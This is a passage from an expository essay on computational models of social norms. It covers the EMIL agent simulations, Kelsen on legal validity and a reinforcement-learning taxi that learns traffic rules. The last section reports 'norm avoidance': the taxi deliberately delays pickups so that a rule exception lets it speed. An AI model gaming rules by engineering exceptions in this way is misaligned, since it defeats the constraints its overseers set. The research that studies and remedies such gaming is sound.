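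*A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* (2009), by Andrighetto, Tummolini and others in the same Rome group, including Conte and Castelfranchi, gives a more careful account of where the demand comes from. They doubt that reasonable expectations are enough to bind anyone. If John tells Alice that Bob will do something, and Alice trusts John, her expectation is reasonable, but Bob did nothing to cause it and it is unclear why he should have to fulfil it. They argue that conventions give rise to tacit agreements, assuming that people can read everyone's silence as confirming what the others expect, and that they share a value of not being hostile. At Imelda's Inn the friends have made it explicit that silence commits nobody, so presumably no binding agreement arises. On this account conventions usually bind because a tacit agreement is added to the regularity, which is close to what Southwood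 and Eriksson say. They also allow that conventions may help norms to emerge, which is all that the story of the office cups requires.

### Why comply, and why one should

If a norm is a demand that people can recognise and still ignore, something has to make them comply. In a chapter of *Social Order in Multiagent Systems* (Conte and Dellarocas, 2001), Conte and Castelfranchi ask whether incentives are good enough. They define an incentive as extra utility that an outside party attaches to an individual's action because the action benefits everyone. They compare agents that respond only to incentives with normative agents, which carry out an obligation for its own sake. When punishment is uncertain, they expect violations to spread quickly among the incentive-based agents, and compliance to fall steeply or even collapse. They expect compliance among normative agents to oscillate or decline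 gradually.

Invented figures show how this could happen. A tram ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €30, and inspectors catch ten fare dodgers a day however many there are. With v dodgers, each faces an expected fine of 30 × 10/v, or 300/v. Dodging pays when 300/v is less than 3, which means when there are more than 100 dodgers. If all 1,000 passengers weigh only money, a rumour that raises the number of dodgers from 90 to 110 makes dodging pay for everyone, and each new dodger lowers the expected fine for the rest. If 750 of the passengers also give respect for the rule a weight of €2, those 750 dodge only when 300/v is less than 1, which takes more than 300 dodgers. After the same rumour, the other 250 stop buying tickets, but they are too few to make the 750 stop.

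For the arithmetic, an economist could treat the €2 as one more preference and say that these passengers respond to incentives like everybody else. But Conte and Castelfranchi also hold that incentives influence people less than a model of rational decision predicts, and can even damage social learning and compliance. If fines lead passengers to think of the fare as a price, the weight of €2 may shrink, and stricter inspection could bring the collapse nearer. A model with fixed preferences leaves out this effect, and experiments would have to show how large it is in any given case.

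The same book opens with a chapter by Sartor, *Why Agents Comply with Norms and Why They Should*, whose title joins two questions that need different kinds of answer. Respect for the rule explains why 750 passengers pay, but it doesn't give a passenger who is unsure whether to respect the rule a reason to do so. Sartor (2006) makes a similar distinction in a working paper on legal validity. He argues that valid law is a purely normative notion that no factual description can replace, and that people who approach law from the inside share this notion even when they disagree about what makes a norm binding. On that view, no theory of motives, whether based on fines or respect, can settle which norms are law. Sartor nevertheless helped write the appendix that formalises Pattaro's theory, so he evidently thought the psychological analysis was worth making precise.

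### A law that nobody has in mind

If a norm is a belief, a legal requirement that nobody has in mind is not yet a norm. Suppose a parliament passes a 900-page bill late one evening, and clause 412 requires innkeepers to keep a register of their guests' allergies from midnight. At midnight, no innkeeper has heard of the clause, and none of the members who voted for it are thinking about it.

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen disagreed. As Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel reconstruct his position, a legal norm exists by being valid, and it is valid if an authorised body enacted it in accordance with higher norms and nobody has repealed it. It binds people who are unaware of it, and it does not depend on the legislators' will, because it stays in force even if they die or stop wanting what they enacted. Kelsen borrowed the sociologist Georg Simmel's comparison with the Pythagorean theorem,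 which holds whether or not anybody is thinking of it. The comparison is limited because the theorem is timeless, while a law starts on a certain date and can lapse. Kelsen held that a norm loses its validity once it stops being effective, so a statute that everyone has ignored for ninety years may no longer be law.

However, a norm's validity alone does not make people act on it. Kelsen conceded that it is people's representation of a norm, a psychological fact, that influences their behaviour. Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel conclude that norms need to be studied both as ideal contents and as they occur in minds.

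Conte and Castelfranchi need a norm that exists outside the agent's head, because in their account a normative belief is a belief that a norm exists. If the norm were only that belief, the belief would be about itself, and an innkeeper could never be wrong about the law. Pattaro avoids this circle because his believer thinks that people must act in a certain way, not that a norm exists. For Conte and Castelfranchi, the social side of the "two-fold object" supplies the outside norm.

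It is less clear what that side contains. If it consists of other people's beliefs and behaviour, it contains nothing about the clause at midnight, and neither does the innkeeper's mind. Impersonal commands are a better candidate, and Kelsen himself called the rule of law a "de-psychologized command", one that nobody needs to will. But then somebody has to decide which texts count as commands, and for clause 412 that depends on the rules of parliamentary procedure, not on the psychology of innkeepers. The difference matters to an innkeeper fined in the first week. By Castelfranchi's standard she has not really violated the norm, because she never recognised it, but a court applying Kelsen's standard would still fine her.

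## What happened when the account was programmed and tested?

Conte and Castelfranchi's first programmed agents were much simpler than their theory. *Homo Socionicus* (Neumann 2008), a survey of simulation models of norms, describes the experiment they published in 1995. Fifty agents live on a 10-by-10 grid with 25 items of food. Each agent starts with a strength of 20. A step uses 1 unit of strength, a meal restores 40, and an agent may attack a neighbour who is eating. An attack takes 4 units from each side, and the stronger agent gets the food.

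The simulation compared three societies of agents. Blind agents attack any agent that is eating when there is no other food, even one that is sure to beat them. Strategic agents attack only those no stronger than themselves. Normative agents follow a finder-keeper rule, under which the first agent to detect a food item owns it and nobody attacks an owner who is eating it. The normative society had the fewest attacks, the highest average strength and by far the most equal distribution of strength. The strategic society was the most unequal, presumably because weak agents made the best targets.

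So a norm can serve a group better than self-interest does, even when self-interest is prudent. But the experiment leaves out how agents acquire the norm, because the programmers built it in. Neumann calls these agents "merely normative automata". They cannot learn the finder-keeper rule, think about it or break it, so they are much like the keep-right robots.

### Emergence and immergence

Conte's group took up the missing part in EMIL (short for "Emergence in the Loop"), a three-year project with six European partners. Emergence is the process by which many individual actions produce a pattern that nobody planned, as when walkers wear a path across a lawn. Immergence is the reverse process, in which a norm present in a society enters the minds of its members and changes what they do. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini argue in *Emergence In the Loop* that social systems need both, because their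 members can notice a pattern and react to it.

Suppose one of the walkers starts telling others to keep to the path. A newcomer who hears this comes to believe that one must not walk on the grass, and stays on the path even when cutting across would be quicker. The path becomes clearer, and the newcomer may rebuke the next person. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì hold that norms emerge because, and to the extent that, they immerge in people's minds in this way. If everybody used the path only because it was short, their use of it would remain a regularity and not become a norm.

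EMIL-A is the group's design for an agent in which this can happen. Its inputs are what other agents do and say, including their requests. A norm recognition module interprets some of these inputs as signs of a norm and stores the result in long-term memory. The agent can add a third normative belief to the two in Conte and Castelfranchi's account, namely that others reward compliance or punish violation. A second module turns these beliefs into a normative goal. The agent decides whether to pursue this goal by comparing the expected utility of complying with that of violating. If it decides to comply, it forms an intention and draws on a stored repertoire of compliant actions.

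The design follows the path from belief to compliance fairly closely. Its main addition is salience, a measure of how prominent a norm seems in the group. An agent that believes in two conflicting norms can use salience to choose between them.

### Telling a norm from a habit

Suppose everybody in a waiting room takes off their coat and takes a numbered ticket. Someone who only counts actions can't tell which of the two is required, but someone who hears the clerk send a man back for a ticket can. The group wanted to know how this ability to recognise norms affects a whole society, and left the decision to comply for later work. In *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*, Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues (2013) compared agents that can recognise norms with imitators that follow the majority.

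Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, studied the effect of a barrier that suddenly stops agents from moving among several social settings. They found that the barrier helped new norms to arise. The agents behind it could form new normative beliefs, and so generate new norms, regardless of which actions were most frequent.

An invented example suggests why. Of twenty people in a waiting room, fifteen just sit down, while five take tickets and tell others to do the same. An imitator copies the majority and sits down. A norm-recogniser needs to hear three such demands before it believes there is a norm. It may hear only one before moving on to the next room, but if the doors are locked, it hears two more and soon makes the demand itself. Recognisers can therefore pick up a demand from a minority, which imitators can't do because they only strengthen what is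 already common.

The distinction still causes trouble for programs that learn norms from data. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews some fifteen years of such methods, several of which treat a behaviour as a possible norm once agents have repeated it often enough. Its objection to one method, which derives obligations from observed behaviour, is that people who take goods in a shop have to pay, but people who take the lift to the tenth floor are not obeying a norm against stairs. Observation also works badly for prohibitions that nobody breaks, since there are no violations to see. EMIL-A can avoid both problems when somebody states the demand, but not when everyone takes the norm for granted and nobody mentions it.

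### A market with two norms

In 2015 the group tested EMIL-I-A, an extension whose agents can internalise a norm, meaning that they stop weighing what they gain or lose by complying and comply as an end in itself. The agents trade services on a network modelled on file-sharing. Providing a service keeps an agent busy for a while, so a selfish agent takes services and never provides any. If all agents do this, no services are available.

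Two norms compete in this market. One is to share whenever asked, and the other is to share only while the service is still of high quality. The first suits a market where services can take any number of clients or where users accept low quality. The second is better when a service can handle only three clients well and users insist on quality.

A norm's salience runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5 when an agent recognises the norm. Each agent updates this value based on what happens around it, using fixed weights.

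| What the agent registers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Its own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Neighbours who comply | +0.33 |
| Neighbours who violate the norm unpunished | −0.66 |
| A punishment that only imposes a cost | +0.33 |
| A punishment with a message that the act broke a norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody invoking the norm | +0.99 |

The weights make a fine with an explanation count three times as much as one without. The group took the weights' values and ranking from earlier psychological research and also checked them in a study with human subjects.

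An agent internalises a norm when the norm's salience reaches 1 and the agent has calculated the same decision ten times in a row. From then on it complies without calculating, but it keeps tracking the norm's salience. It drops the norm if that salience falls to 0 and the rival norm is more salient.

In the hardest test, fifty agents that already knew both norms went through 20,000 time steps. At first, capacity was unlimited, users wanted high quality, and the agents internalised "always share". At step 2,000, capacity fell to three clients, and the agents switched to sharing only high-quality services. At step 5,000, users began to accept low quality, and the agents switched back. At step 15,000, users demanded high quality again, and the agents again internalised the norm of sharing only high-quality services.

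The group then mixed these agents with others that learn only which actions bring a good payoff. The share of successful transactions, averaged over 25 runs, rose with the number of internalisers among the fifty agents. This is weaker evidence for internalisation than it seems. The payoff learners never punish, because punishing reduces their own payoff, while the internalisers ignore that loss when they decide whether to punish. The two types therefore differ in willingness to enforce norms as well as in ability to internalise them. Separating the two effects would require a third type that recognises and enforces norms but always calculates before complying.

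Two smaller results bear more directly on the theory. When no agent knew the norms at the start, none ever recognised them, but five informed agents out of fifty were enough to start recognition. Agents could also break an internalised norm in an emergency, as a driver might run a red light to make way for an ambulance. Their neighbours counted each exception as an unpunished violation, so frequent emergencies lowered the norm's salience and agents went back to calculating whether to comply. A real driver who saw the ambulance would be unlikely to conclude that red lights matter less.

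### What critics found missing

Designers of a rival BDI architecture complained that EMIL agents obey every norm they recognise. This is fair to say of a model that tests only recognition, but in the full design agents compare the results of complying and violating. EMIL-I-A agents that have not yet internalised a norm violate it when they think punishment is unlikely enough.

A better objection is that the agents have too few reasons for complying. Fabiola López y López and colleagues had proposed social, rebellious and opportunistic agents, among others, which differ in how they prioritize the goals that a norm would help or hinder. In EMIL-I-A, an agent at first holds a normative goal only as a means of avoiding punishment and gaining rewards. Conte and Castelfranchi had insisted that an agent can comply out of respect for the norm from the start, but in the program something like respect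 appears only after ten calculations have had the same outcome.

Neumann, who worked within the EMIL project, wanted simulation models to show how a norm spreads, how it changes the agents, and what it does for the society. The finder-keeper model shows only the last of these, while Robert Axelrod's well-known 1986 model shows the first two. Its twenty players can cheat and can punish cheats at some loss to themselves, and the more successful players have more offspring. Punishing cheats did not reliably stop the cheating, but when players could also punish those who failed to punish, it almost disappeared in all five runs. However, Axelrod's players do not know that there is a norm and only adjust how bold and how vengeful they are.

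According to Neumann, later models had improved on both but still showed little of what goes on inside an agent, and internalisation was the least developed part. He objected that agents in one of these models, by Harko Verhagen, can lose an internalised norm from one step to the next, whereas people find such norms hard to give up. EMIL-I-A, which came later, does specify a mechanism for internalisation, but the same objection seems to apply, since its agents replaced an internalised norm three times in one run. The group would reply that it wanted flexible agents, which is sensible for a market but less convincing as a model of how a person comes to regard stealing as wrong.

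Psychologists also describe internalisation as more than a change in how often someone calculates. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish between people who comply to avoid shame, people who accept the value behind a rule, and people who have made it part of who they are. Lawrence Kohlberg asked children whether a man may steal a medicine to save his wife, and studied how their reasons changed with age, from fear of the police to the value of a life. An EMIL-I-A agent doesn't have reasons of this kind that could change.

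The simulations show that the account is definite enough to program, and that agents built this way can pick up norms and change them. They cannot show that people work the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert compared several versions of a famous model of residential segregation, each with different assumptions about the residents, and could not tell them apart by their results. Finding out whether people respond differently to a fine when it is explained would require an experiment in which people are fined.

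### Did the work reach the law?

In 2008 Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen described a shift in the field from a legal view of norms, in which an authority issues them ready-made to agents, to an interactionist view, in which they arise from agents' interactions. The EMIL researchers wanted a concept that covers both. In the *Introduction* to the group's book *Minding Norms*, Andrighetto (2013) proposes that norms are behaviours that spread through a society provided that the corresponding prescriptions and mental representations spread too.

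Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte addressed lawyers in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, asking readers of an Italian journal of law and informatics whether social norms differ from regularities among entities with no concept of a norm. But the simulations are much closer to the interactionist side. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini had described a norm, intuitively, as a "legitimate prescription" and listed how to make legitimacy operational as one of the project's open questions. In the 2015 model, the group still named the legitimacy of a norm's source as something from which people infer the norm's importance, but none of the six weights represents legitimacy. An agent that receives a fine with a message takes it equally seriously whichever neighbour sent it, so it could not distinguish the city's no-entry sign from a gang's barrier if the gang explained itself.

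Salience is closer to what Kelsen called effectiveness than to validity, since it falls to zero if violations go unpunished for long enough. The unread clause about guests' allergies is like the norms in the run with no informed agents, where nothing ever happens. The simulated market has no body with the power to enact a norm, so nothing in it could make such a clause valid.

### A taxi that learns traffic rules

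*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, returns to norms that already exist when agents encounter them. It notes that the EMIL-A architecture does not represent sanctions explicitly or explain in detail how agents plan normative actions. The point about sanctions is true of the basic design, but EMIL-I-A has explicit punishments and sanctions.

The thesis uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a judge that monitors the agent and reports violations. The judge contains "avatars", models of interested parties such as a taxi company and the police. Each supplies arguments about when a norm applies.

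One rule, for example, prohibits stopping on the road. The company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception. The police avatar counters that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the exception and restores the rule. The judge works out which arguments survive. If the taxi has stopped and the rule stands, the judge sends a signal of −1; otherwise, it sends 0.

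For every action, the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. In an example from the thesis, a taxi has to pick up a customer in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit, and there is parking close by.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

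The taxi first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which leaves 30 and 50 km/h, and then picks the one with the higher reward, so it drives on at 50. Alcaraz rejects the simpler method of subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough reward would then outweigh any violation, as a valuable enough short cut did at the closed street. Under the strict ordering, no reward can outweigh a violation, but the agent will still commit one if every available action leads to one.

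Alcaraz tested the system on a taxi in a small grid world, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi broke no rules and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another version, human intervention sometimes reinstated the speeding rule when an exception would have lifted it, and the taxi learned to respect that too. In a more tolerant variant, which accepts one expected violation, the taxi cut across some pavement to earn more points.

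In one version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The taxi again broke no rules and earned the maximum of 140.5 points, but it waited to pick anyone up until the evening, when the rules treated a taxi with a passenger as late and allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, meaning that an agent deliberately brings about an exception so that a norm no longer binds it. The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn further estimates that steer it away from states or routes that count as avoidance. This covers an agent that avoids a norm on its own, but not two agents that create exceptions for each other.

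Castelfranchi's claim that a norm prescribes a motive as well as an act is more useful here than it was for ordinary speed limits. One taxi may be late because of a traffic jam, and another because it waited in order to be late. Both may drive at the same speed under the same exception, so they differ only in why they are late. Alcaraz likewise suggests studying agents' intentions, because the method has trouble distinguishing a legitimate exception from an excuse.

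The trained taxi has no normative beliefs in Conte and Castelfranchi's sense. The arguments about parking spots and exceptions belong to the avatars, which the operator can remove after training to protect the parties' private information. The taxi then retains only a set of estimates for each situation. If it causes an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars and reconstruct which norms applied, but they cannot find out from the taxi whether it knew those norms.
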